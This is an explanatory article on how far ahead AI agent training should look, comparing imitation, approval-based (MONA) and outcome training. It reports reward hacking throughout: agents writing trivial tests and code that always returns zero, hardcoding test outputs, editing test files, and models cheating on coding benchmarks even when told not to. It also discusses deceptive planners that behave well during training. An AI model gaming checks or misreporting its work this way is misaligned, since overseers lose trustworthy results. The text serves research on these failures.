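# Training AI agents by outcome, by approval or by imitation: how far ahead the training should look

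## Three ways to train an agent that acts over many steps

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, called the agent, to make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which the next is made. The agent acts, its environment responds, and a number called the reward scores what happened. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers long used these methods mainly for games and robots. Developers now also use them on language models that write software or operate a computer. These tasks can take many steps before anyone can tell whether they went well.

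Because of that delay, a developer must choose how many later steps should count when training rewards or penalises an early action. They can use no rewards and have the agent copy a person. They can count only the present step and rely on someone's judgement of where it leads. Or they can count everything up to the final result. The choice affects how good the agent can become and how easily it learns to cheat.

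### One task, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a small version of a job a company might want a model to do, turning written requests into working code. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a Google DeepMind method that trains each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's approval. The agent reads a problem in plain English, such as deciding whether a triangle is isosceles when its sides are given as three positive whole numbers. It writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output that correct code should give, and then writes the code. A fixed language model rates the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness. The code also scores from 0 to 1, based on how many of the agent's own tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The rater's instructions don't include checking whether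 the ten tests cover the problem.

The state is what the agent sees when it acts. In this task, that is first the problem, and later the problem and the tests. An action is what the agent produces in that state, here a whole block of text. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and training changes the policy. A step is one action, or a block of actions, that ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. An episode is one run from problem to finished code, and in this task it has two steps.

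Each step t brings a reward r_t. The return from step t adds that reward to the ones that follow it, up to the last step T:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, gives later rewards less weight. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to be quick. At γ = 0 only the present step's reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent completely myopic. At γ = 1 all rewards count in full, which works when episodes have a known end.

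A discount gives rewards less weight the later they come. The optimisation horizon, k, is the number of steps, counting the present one, whose rewards train the present action, and any later rewards are ignored. In the coding task, if k = 1, only the rating of the tests trains the test-writing. If k = 2, the score of the code trains it too.

Two invented episodes show the difference. In one, the agent writes ten thorough tests, the rater scores them 0.9, and the code passes seven. In the other, it writes ten easy and nearly identical tests, the rater scores them 0.8, and the code passes them all. Farquhar and colleagues weighted the test rating at a tenth of the code score. With those weights and no discount, the thorough episode returns 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 and the easy one returns 0.08 + 1.0 = 1.08, so training with k = 2 favours easy tests. With k = 1, the test-writing step is trained only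 on the weighted test rating, which is 0.09 for the thorough tests and 0.08 for the easy ones, so training favours thorough tests. The difference is only 0.01, and if the rater scored both sets the same, training with k = 1 would favour neither.

### What each method does to the policy

Imitation (k = 0) raises the probability of the actions that a demonstrator took or would take, and it uses no reward. For example, a skilled programmer writes tests and code for many problems, and the agent learns to produce similar text.

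Approval training (k = 1) needs an overseer, which may be a person, a group or another model. The overseer reads the tests and rates them by what it expects them to lead to, without seeing what happens next. That rating, plus any reward the step earns by itself, strengthens or weakens only the action being rated.

Outcome training (k = the whole episode) uses the episode's final result to score every action the agent took. If the code scores well, training also makes the tests the agent wrote before it more likely, regardless of what a reader would have thought of them.

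The numbering follows Farquhar and colleagues, who describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement on an expert's policy and MONA as a one-step improvement. An agent trained with a low k can still work on long projects. For example, an overseer might approve of good tests because they will help with the code later, and an agent trained on those ratings learns to write good tests. The foresight comes from the overseer's judgement, whereas in outcome training it comes from trial and error.

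### Reward hacking

The easy tests are an example of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high measured reward but that the designer would reject if they understood it. Measured reward is the score the training process records. True value is how well the behaviour does what the designer really intended, and there is often no way to measure it outside an experiment.

In the coding experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also ran the agent's code against ten to twenty good tests per problem that they did not use in training. They trained ten agents with each method. Agents trained on reward from the whole episode earned high measured reward but scored low on the held-out tests. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, described the trick to the podcaster Daniel Filan. If the problem is to count something in a list, the agent tests only a corner case such as the empty list, for which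 the right answer is zero, and then writes code that always returns zero.

Code that always returns zero would fail any decent set of tests, and the easy tests earn little reward by themselves, so the agent needs both to get a high return. Combining them is a multi-step reward hack, meaning one that takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. A single-step reward hack needs no preparation. For example, the agent can write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output, which passes the tests however thorough they are. Lindner told Filan that the agents sometimes did this, and that the penalty on long programs was there to stop it. Sycophancy, where a chatbot gives users the answer that matches their beliefs, is also a single-step hack.

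Shortening the horizon helps only against multi-step hacks, because it works by cutting the link between preparing a hack and being rewarded for it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent. An agent has fewer ways to fool a judge in one step than over several, when it can first damage the means of evaluation and then exploit that damage. They call the argument pragmatic, which is fair, since it depends on the designer being able to choose steps small enough to judge well.

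### Where feedback comes from, and how far back it travels

Each of these methods involves two choices that people often confuse. The first is where the feedback comes from: a demonstrator's example, an overseer's judgement or the final result. The second is how far back to credit earlier actions for a later reward. This second choice is part of credit assignment, the problem of dividing the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it.

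Most of the confusion concerns process supervision, which means giving feedback on each step, either alongside or instead of feedback on the final result. For example, a mathematics model might get a mark for every line of its working. Even though each mark covers only one line, this often still trains the model to plan ahead, because the training algorithm adds up the marks.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, shows how. Its training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to one question and scores each against the group's average. With outcome supervision, every token of an answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) gets the same credit, namely the normalised score of the whole answer. With process supervision, a separate model scores each reasoning step, and each token gets the sum of the normalised scores r̃ for its own step and all later ones:

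$$\hat{A}_t = \tilde{r}_t + \tilde{r}_{t+1} + \dots + \tilde{r}_T$$

Suppose three steps have normalised scores of +0.5, −0.2 and +1.0. If each step is credited with its own score plus all later scores, the totals are 1.3, 0.8 and 1.0, so training makes the poor middle step more likely because a good step came after it. If each step were credited only with its own score, the middle step would get −0.2 and become less likely.

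Two recent papers use process supervision with quite different horizons. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which aims at shorter reasoning, passes its step rewards back to earlier steps and combines them with a reward for the final answer. In *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), the model adds, drops and links pieces of evidence, and the reward for each such action goes only to the tokens that produced it. A bad addition can therefore lose credit even when a useful deletion follows.

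The two decisions make a table with four cells:

| | Later rewards carried back to earlier actions | Later rewards not carried back |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback on the final result only** | Outcome training, including GRPO with outcome supervision | Only the last action learns anything |
| **Feedback on each step** | Process supervision with a full horizon, as in *DeepSeekMath* | Approval training, including MONA; ordinary RLHF on single replies |

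Imitation has no cell, since a demonstrator supplies an action to copy and there is no reward to carry anywhere.

RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three stages. Developers start with a language model that can follow questions, then collect human preferences between replies and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model. The prompt usually comes from a dataset, and the whole reply counts as one action in a one-step episode. Implementations usually set γ = 1, which Lambert explains makes every token part of the same action rather than lengthening the horizon. Because the episode has only one step, k = 1 and k = the whole episode are the same, and the reply is both the step and the final result. RLHF could therefore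 go in either row of the right-hand column. It fits better in the lower one, because the reward model predicts what a human judge would prefer and no one waits to see what the user does with the answer. Developers can also treat a conversation of several turns as one long episode, and if they then credit early turns with what happens later, the method moves to the left-hand column.

The coding task gives the clearest evidence that the columns matter. Farquhar and colleagues gave both sets of agents the same feedback, including ratings of the tests, and varied only whether the score for the code also counted toward the reward for the test-writing step. Agents learned the easy-test trick only when it did, so rating the tests did not prevent this as long as the later reward could outweigh the rating.

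In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report a related failure in mathematics. They trained language models on scores for each reasoning step and summed the future scores in the standard way. The opening steps, in which a model thinks about the problem before solving it, tended to score well, and the models learned to produce those steps and leave the problem unsolved. Their remedy was to credit each step with the lowest score from that point on instead of the sum, so that a run of high-scoring steps no longer accumulates credit. This method still carries later rewards back to earlier steps but combines them differently, so training with a long horizon can use more than one rule for assigning credit.

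Feedback on steps can also be wrong whatever the horizon. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on a video-editing agent that received rewards for good working habits such as visual inspection and reflection. After the 30th training update, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. The designers could detect the problem because they could measure the final result they wanted, but a designer who uses approval because results are hard to measure would not have this warning.

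Most work so far has been in the upper left cell. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) observes that most research on rewards that a program can check uses only the final answer, and that interest in process rewards declined once those methods became strong. The 2026 papers above suggest that some interest remains.

### What a designer has to choose

The most visible choice is the horizon, which is how far ahead the training looks. As a rule of thumb, Farquhar and colleagues expect a longer horizon to produce a more powerful agent with more opportunity for multi-step hacks, although they construct a case in which looking two steps ahead earns less reward than looking one step ahead.

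When the horizon is shorter than the full episode, an overseer has to supply part of the training signal, so the source of approval needs as much thought as the horizon. It could be a programmer's opinion, a language model with a checklist or a research team that spends weeks on one decision. The most important factor for safety is how much the rating depends on what happens after the action. If the overseer waits to see whether the code passes before rating the tests, the outcome influences the rating, and k = 1 offers much less protection than it appears to.

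The designer also has to choose the size of a step. Many tasks have a natural unit, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a web server, but the designer can combine or split these units. If the agent in the coding task submitted its tests and code together as one action, the easy-test trick would become a single-step hack, and a horizon of one would not prevent it. A value of k therefore means little until the designer has fixed the step size, because one step that covers a week of work reaches further ahead than ten steps of one mouse click each.

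## Training by imitation

Training by imitation, the method with k = 0, is more common than it sounds. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures and translation systems copy human translators, though the designers of these systems rarely think of the work as imitation.

### Copying a demonstrator

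The simplest version is behaviour cloning, which turns the task into a prediction problem. The designer records a demonstrator, who may be a person or another model, over n episodes of T steps each. The record holds the state s and the action a at every step. The designer then looks for the policy π that makes the recorded actions most probable, which means minimising this loss:

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

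A step adds 0.11 to the loss if the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Language models learn to predict text by minimising the same loss, with each token as an action.

After training, the agent's own actions determine which states it meets. It can therefore predict held-out demonstrations well and still do badly on its own, so the designer has to test it by letting it run whole episodes. Suppose an agent learns to write software from a careful programmer's records. Once it makes a mistake the programmer would never make, the file is unlike any in the records, and the agent has no example of how to repair it. It becomes more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything it has seen.

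### How small errors add up

This is compounding error, and Ross and Bagnell derived a bound on the resulting loss in 2010. Let ε be the share of the demonstrator's steps on which the agent would have acted differently, and let R be the maximum total reward in an episode. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a version of the bound in which the agent's expected return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most about R × T × ε.

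If an episode has 100 steps worth up to one point each, and the agent errs on 1% of them, the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100 points, which is every point available. Ross and Bagnell showed that the bound is tight, using an environment with only three states. The loss grows so quickly when the agent can't recover from an error, like a car that can't return to the road once it has left. With a 1% chance of leaving at each step, the car leaves the road in 63% of episodes, and the average loss across all episodes is about 37 points. Doubling the episode to 200 steps roughly triples the average loss, to 114 points.

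The usual remedy is to have the demonstrator label each state the agent reaches with the action they would have taken there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced a method for this, called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). In each round, the agent and the demonstrator share control in proportions that the designer sets, and the demonstrator labels every state that comes up. The designer adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) notes that this differs from most reinforcement learning, which trains only on fresh data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell used DAgger to train agents to steer in a racing game, with a human demonstrator, and to play Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator. It did better than earlier methods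 in both games.

With DAgger the bound becomes μ × T × ε. The recovery constant μ is the most the agent can lose from one wrong action if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. In the example above, this gives μ × 100 × 0.01 = μ. If the agent loses two points on a wrong turn before the demonstrator gets the car back on the road, it loses about two points out of 100 overall. If there is a cliff beside the road, μ can be as large as R, in which case the labels don't improve the bound. DAgger also needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training, which can be expensive.

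Foster and colleagues found that plain cloning can often do without this help. They studied demonstrators who always act the same way in the same state, and policies that use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is then no more than

$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the episode, which this literature calls the horizon, doesn't appear. For a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of R whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a point, R itself grows with T, so the loss grows in proportion to T but not to its square.

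The proof compares whole episodes instead of single steps. Until the agent first departs from what the demonstrator would do, both are in the same states and earn the same reward, so the agent loses, on average, at most R times the chance that it ever departs. More demonstrations reduce that chance, however long the episodes are. The car that errs on 1% of its steps still loses 37 points, but longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so an agent trained on them should have a lower error rate per step.

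Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also proved that no method of labelling the agent's own states can do better in general. But one of the candidate policies must match the demonstrator exactly, or the penalty for long episodes can return. If the demonstrator acts partly at random and every step gives a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of T.

Their experiments show the same limits. They trained agents to make a simulated figure walk and to play the Atari game BeamRider, and longer episodes did not significantly increase the loss. Each agent had the same network architecture as its demonstrator, which guaranteed that the agent could match the demonstrator. When the task was to close a string of brackets in the right order, the loss did grow with length, because longer strings required a more complex policy. Human demonstrators vary from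 day to day, and a designer can't be sure that a given network can represent what they do, so the favourable bound is not reliable for agents that copy people.

### Imitation in language models

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning applied to a language model. Developers collect good answers, written by people or by a stronger model, and train the model to reproduce them. It has the usual weakness of behaviour cloning, because the model learns from the demonstrator's partial answers but then has to continue its own.

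On-policy distillation deals with this in much the way DAgger does, with a stronger model as the demonstrator. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, described it in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). The agent writes an answer, and the stronger model then reads it and computes the probability that it would have given to each token at that point. The score for token x_t is

$$\log \pi_{\text{demonstrator}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{agent}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

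If the agent gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the demonstrator would have given it 0.05, the score is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. The score's average over the agent's own answers is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, which is zero when the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrator.

The company ran this on reinforcement learning software with the discount factor set to zero, so each token got credit only for its own score. It found that a higher discount factor did not help in practice. The method is a form of imitation because the score measures only resemblance to the demonstrator, though it otherwise looks like approval training with k = 1.

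One of the company's examples, a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, shows what a zero discount does. The right answer is that none are left because they melt, but the agent treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The demonstrator's scores penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it.

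On-policy distillation takes little compute when a good demonstrator already exists. According to figures from Qwen3's developers, cited by Thinking Machines Lab, a model that had first learned from recorded answers scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. In Thinking Machines Lab's own attempt, fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts brought a small model to 60%, and about 150 updates of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. Extrapolating from the trend, the company estimated that ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%.

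These comparisons leave out the cost of making the demonstrator. Anyone who chooses imitation for its safety also needs to know how the demonstrator was trained, because an agent that copies it well will also copy any reward hack it learned. The company's demonstrator, Qwen3-8B, had itself been through reinforcement learning. The company calls the distillation score "unhackable" in the sense that a good score always means behaviour to which the demonstrator assigns high probability, but that behaviour could include a reward hack.

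### The argument that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept extinction if they did. An agent that took control and let everyone die would be a very bad imitation because it would be easy to tell apart from a person, and training pushes the agent towards good imitations. They contrast this with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained to be competent rather than to resemble people.

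The argument rules out only what no demonstrator would do. People commit fraud and write malware, and a faithful imitator would do the same in situations where its demonstrators did. In the coding task from the previous section, an imitator couldn't discover the easy-tests trick by being rewarded for it, but it could learn the trick from a programmer who used it.

Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter consider involve a planner inside the predictor. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about, and that a component making those decisions could seek power to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this component needs to model only how its choices affect the prediction. Its choices would never have had a visible effect outside the computation, so a model in which it also acts on the outside world would be more complicated and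 no more accurate. The component could model the world in detail, as it must to predict people, without treating the world as something it can change.

Yudkowsky has also pointed out that anything able to simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but note that a simulated plan is only an intermediate result. If the imitator works out how someone would manufacture computers, it uses the plan to predict that person's next action. It does not send emails or spend money to carry the plan out. It also only has to simulate ordinary human planning, which stops far short of seizing every available resource.

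Hubinger and colleagues raised a harder case in 2019, arguing that training might produce a planner with a goal of its own. It would behave well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its goal afterwards. Their examples concerned reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to imitation and reply that a network containing such a planner must also contain a part that predicts what a human would do. During training, the planner is useful only for letting that part's output through, and a constant could do that equally well. Training would therefore tend to put the planner's parameters to better use, and the planner couldn't control how training changes it because it has only one acceptable choice.

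Cohen and Hutter say that this last reply is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture. All their replies rest on reasoning about which internal models training would favour, not on experiments. That reasoning also fits behaviour cloning better than later methods. In cloning, the agent trains only on recorded situations. In DAgger and on-policy distillation, its own output shapes what it sees next, so a model of its effects on the world could explain some of what it sees. With a discount of zero, however, training gives the agent no credit for exploiting those effects.

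The other main objection is that an imperfect imitator may go wrong in ways no human would. David Krueger has suggested that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an agent might learn the simpler one and pursue X by extreme means. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all its data. A policy that acts like a human in most situations and like a perfect optimiser in a few is more complicated than one that acts like a human throughout. And even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee a result.

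Christiano has described a stranger possibility, that a very general predictor might explain its data as the work of intelligent beings who reproduce human behaviour for a time and then insert errors that serve their own ends. To do this, the beings would have to pick out our world from a range of worlds worth influencing. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor could explain the same data more simply by sampling from that range directly, without the beings.

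These answers assume an imitator good enough to distinguish human behaviour from behaviour that closely resembles it. An ordinary imitator's errors can compound until it reaches situations its demonstrations don't cover, where it may act quite unlike a person. But taking control of anything important would require many effective actions in a row, and cloning does not select errors for what they achieve. Accidents are therefore a more plausible danger than schemes with a mediocre imitator.

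### When the agent cannot match the demonstrator

Christiano's main worry about imitation is more practical. In *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital, he grants that an agent which never does anything its user wouldn't do would be safe in a simple and robust way. But machines and people have different abilities, so in any rich setting the agent won't be able to copy everything the demonstrator does, and training can only produce an approximation.

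In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the rest the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can drop them just as the person does. By many natural measures, the best imitation is to drop the blocks every time. The reverse KL divergence used in on-policy distillation is log(1/0.05), or about 3, for a robot that always fails. It is infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly, because the person never does that. The designer wants a slow success, which is absent from the demonstrations.

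DAgger doesn't solve this, because the demonstrator would keep recommending fast movements that the robot can't make. A language model has no such physical limit, since it can produce any text its demonstrator can, but it may lack the knowledge or capacity behind the text. Thinking Machines Lab notes, citing Gudibande and colleagues' *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), that models trained on another model's answers can pick up its style and confidence without its factual accuracy. In both cases the agent copies the parts of the behaviour that it can, which may not be the parts that mattered.

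Christiano thought the sensible response was to go back to maximising something. The designer could infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and reward that, or have a rater score how well each action carries out the intended behaviour. The rater could recognise a slow success as what the person wanted. Using a rater replaces imitation with approval training and brings back the risk that the agent learns to exploit the rater. He acknowledged the dangers of maximisation and thought it was worth trying for a while to repair direct imitation first.

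### Going beyond the demonstrator

The cloning loss is lowest when the policy matches the demonstrator, and it penalises a better action as much as a worse one that the demonstrator is equally unlikely to take. Imitation therefore puts no direct pressure on the agent to improve on what it copies. Even one step of reward adds some of that pressure, which is part of the case for MONA. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and went from random play to expert level without demonstrations.

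An imitator can still do better than the person it copies. If a demonstrator makes random mistakes in 5% of cases, an agent that learns how often the demonstrator takes each action, and always takes the most probable one, will avoid those mistakes. An agent that copies many people can also combine skills that no one of them has all of. Christiano suggests improving the demonstrator by recording a person working with an AI system's help, then training the next system on what the two do together.

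In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that imitation learning has a deeper limit, which is that it can't teach a system continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Byrnes means a demanding form of it, in which the learner develops whole new ways of understanding a subject, each built on the last, as a 15-year-old does over 20 years of becoming an expert.

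Byrnes's thought experiment starts with a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning, improving over a million updates to its weights. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is trained on a record of this whole process to predict the program's next move. The designer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. Byrnes expects that it could not keep improving over the next ten million moves and end up playing far better than anything in its training data. To do so, it would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, what the original program achieved by changing its weights millions of times. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this by running the other learning algorithm inside itself, but Byrnes thinks no practical network could. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after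 a month of studying a known branch of mathematics, but not the process by which Joe would spend years developing a new branch.

Several readers objected that a language model's weights aren't its only memory, because it can write notes and read them later. Byrnes replied that if a model's training data contained no linear algebra, it would read every sentence of a textbook on the subject with the same weights, not trained on linear algebra, and its notes would be as unintelligible to it as the book. One reader answered that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own way of reading. Byrnes says that nobody has run the experiment.

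Others argued that the limit comes from transformers, not imitation. A transformer performs only a fixed number of operations in sequence for each token, whereas a network that carries a large changing state from step to step might be able to imitate a learning process. One reader reported a small success with such a network. Trained on episodes of 50 steps, it learned to imitate an algorithm that finds the best of several gambles by trial and error, and it kept learning up to step 100. Byrnes accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that any network could learn it at a useful scale. He also doubts published claims that agents have learned by imitation how to learn, because an agent that quickly reaches its demonstrator's level may have learned only the demonstrator's strategy. One reader offered a graph as a counterexample, but it didn't show the agent beating the best score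 it had seen its demonstrator get.

The achievements of current language models can't settle the question, since developers train them by reinforcement learning as well as by imitation. Byrnes doesn't expect language models to acquire useful new concepts by retraining on their own output, but he treats this as a separate question. If such a system did learn continually, he would credit the retraining procedure, not imitation. His claim therefore matters most for a purely imitative agent that is meant to work for months in a field people don't yet understand, and much less for jobs that people already do well and have recorded in detail.

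## Training on outcomes

Outcome training requires only a way to check the result, whereas imitation requires a demonstrator who can already do the task, at least in part. The developer lets the agent attempt a task several times, scores each final result automatically, and makes everything the agent did in the better attempts more likely. Developers use this procedure for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and for agents that spend hours editing files and running commands.

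### How one score reaches every action

The procedure rests on the policy gradient, a formula for changing the policy's parameters θ so that the expected reward J goes up:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The gradient of log π is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that makes action a_t more likely in state s_t. The advantage A_t measures how much better things went than expected. It sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if it is negative.

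Methods differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. REINFORCE, an early one, uses the return of the whole episode for every action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that this makes learning noisy, because every token gets the same signal whatever it contributed. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to help estimate a separate advantage for each token. GRPO has no critic and compares each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

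$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a programming task and two pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failed one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

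Every token the agent wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's number. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this from the general formula for the case where the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted.

The strength of the push depends on how many attempts in the group succeed:

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
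|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| None, or all 8 | No passes, or 0 | 0, or no failures |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on programming and office tasks, with eight attempts at each task. To account for this, for most types of task they temporarily dropped tasks the agent kept failing and favoured those it had recently solved about a quarter of the time.

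An answer to a maths question is a single step, like a chatbot's reply, so the choice of horizon makes no difference. But an agent that runs commands and reads the results may take hundreds of steps before it gets a final score. The same calculation then assigns credit to all of those steps, and the choice of horizon matters.

### Strategies that nobody taught

The best-known demonstration of what this can achieve is R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek-AI (2025) described in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company started from a language model that had learned to predict text and skipped the usual fine-tuning on human-written answers, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Training ran for 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Fixed rules rewarded the model for a correct final answer and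 for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places, but not for the quality of its reasoning.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work, revisit earlier steps and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it examples of this. Training can only strengthen what the agent already does at least sometimes, so traces of these habits must have been present from the start, but the developers didn't have to know which habits would help.

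The main attraction of outcome training is that a developer who can recognise a right answer doesn't need to know how to reach it, and nobody has to judge the steps. The agent can find a move or strategy that an expert would have marked down, such as AlphaGo's move 37 in Go, which commentators at first thought was a mistake. Checking outcomes also takes little enough work to repeat millions of times, which would be impossible if a human overseer had to read each step.

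R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-answer. Outcome training did not reward reasoning that people could follow. To get the released model, R1, DeepSeek-AI added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance.

### When the check accepts bad work

Suppose one of the two successful attempts in the example above passed only because the agent, at its twelfth step, edited the test file so that every test would pass. That step gets +1.73, the same as each legitimate step in the other successful attempt. The six failed attempts may contain a lot of sound work, but every step in them gets −0.58.

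Averaging over many attempts corrects some of these errors. A harmless habit appears in both good and bad attempts, so its credits and penalties roughly cancel. The credit for editing the test file doesn't cancel, because attempts that include the edit nearly always pass. Since the edit does raise the measured reward, dividing credit more accurately would further reinforce the habit of editing the file.

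A method from *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) shows why. It is meant to stop GRPO from rewarding mistakes in successful attempts and penalising progress in failed ones. A language model compares successful and failed attempts at a task and picks out a short stretch of a successful one that may have made the difference. The method then restores the environment to its state just before and just after that stretch, and the agent continues several times from each point. If the agent succeeds in 25% of runs from before the stretch and 75% from after it, the stretch gets a bonus proportional to the difference of 0.5. On simulated household, shopping and search tasks, the method improved average performance over GRPO by 7% for one model and 10% for another. But if the stretch contained the edit to the test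 file, nearly every run from after it would succeed, and the edit would get a larger bonus than honest progress usually does.

Tasks that no honest attempt can pass do the most harm. If the tests contain an error that rejects correct solutions, an attempt can pass only by accident or by cheating. If one of eight attempts passes by cheating and the other seven fail, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65.

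Unsound checks are common in the environments that developers use. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests for the repair. In 22.4% of the tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct one, and a stronger attacker raised the figure to 57.8%. Rajan also ran 873 attempts from an open coding agent's training data alongside the correct repairs, and a language model judged that 6.9% of the attempts were wrong repairs that the tests had rewarded. Many of these may be ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate cheats, but training reinforces both in the same way.

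DeepSeek-AI used fixed rules to set rewards for reasoning tasks, partly because it had found that agents learn to exploit reward models. It later needed reward models to train for general helpfulness, but used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Cheating on long programming tasks

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. It includes a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model cheated in 80% of its attempts at one task. The model still cheated in 70% of attempts when asked not to reward hack, and in 95% when asked to use methods the task's designer likely intended. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus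 4.8 at repairing software. The auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the agent had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

Two benchmarks from 2026 test agents on longer projects. For *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 tasks that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as rewriting a large program in another language. They tested 13 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with five attempts at each task, for 1,300 attempts in all. They used a language model to help check the full record of each attempt for signs of cheating.

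In 13.8% of attempts the agent did something that looked like the start of an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a clear way round the tests. Among the models with the most attempts, the rate of submitted exploits ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26.0% for GPT-5.5. These figures are lower bounds, because the audit could find only cheating that left a trace. The benchmark's defences caught every exploit the audit identified, so none of those earned any reward.

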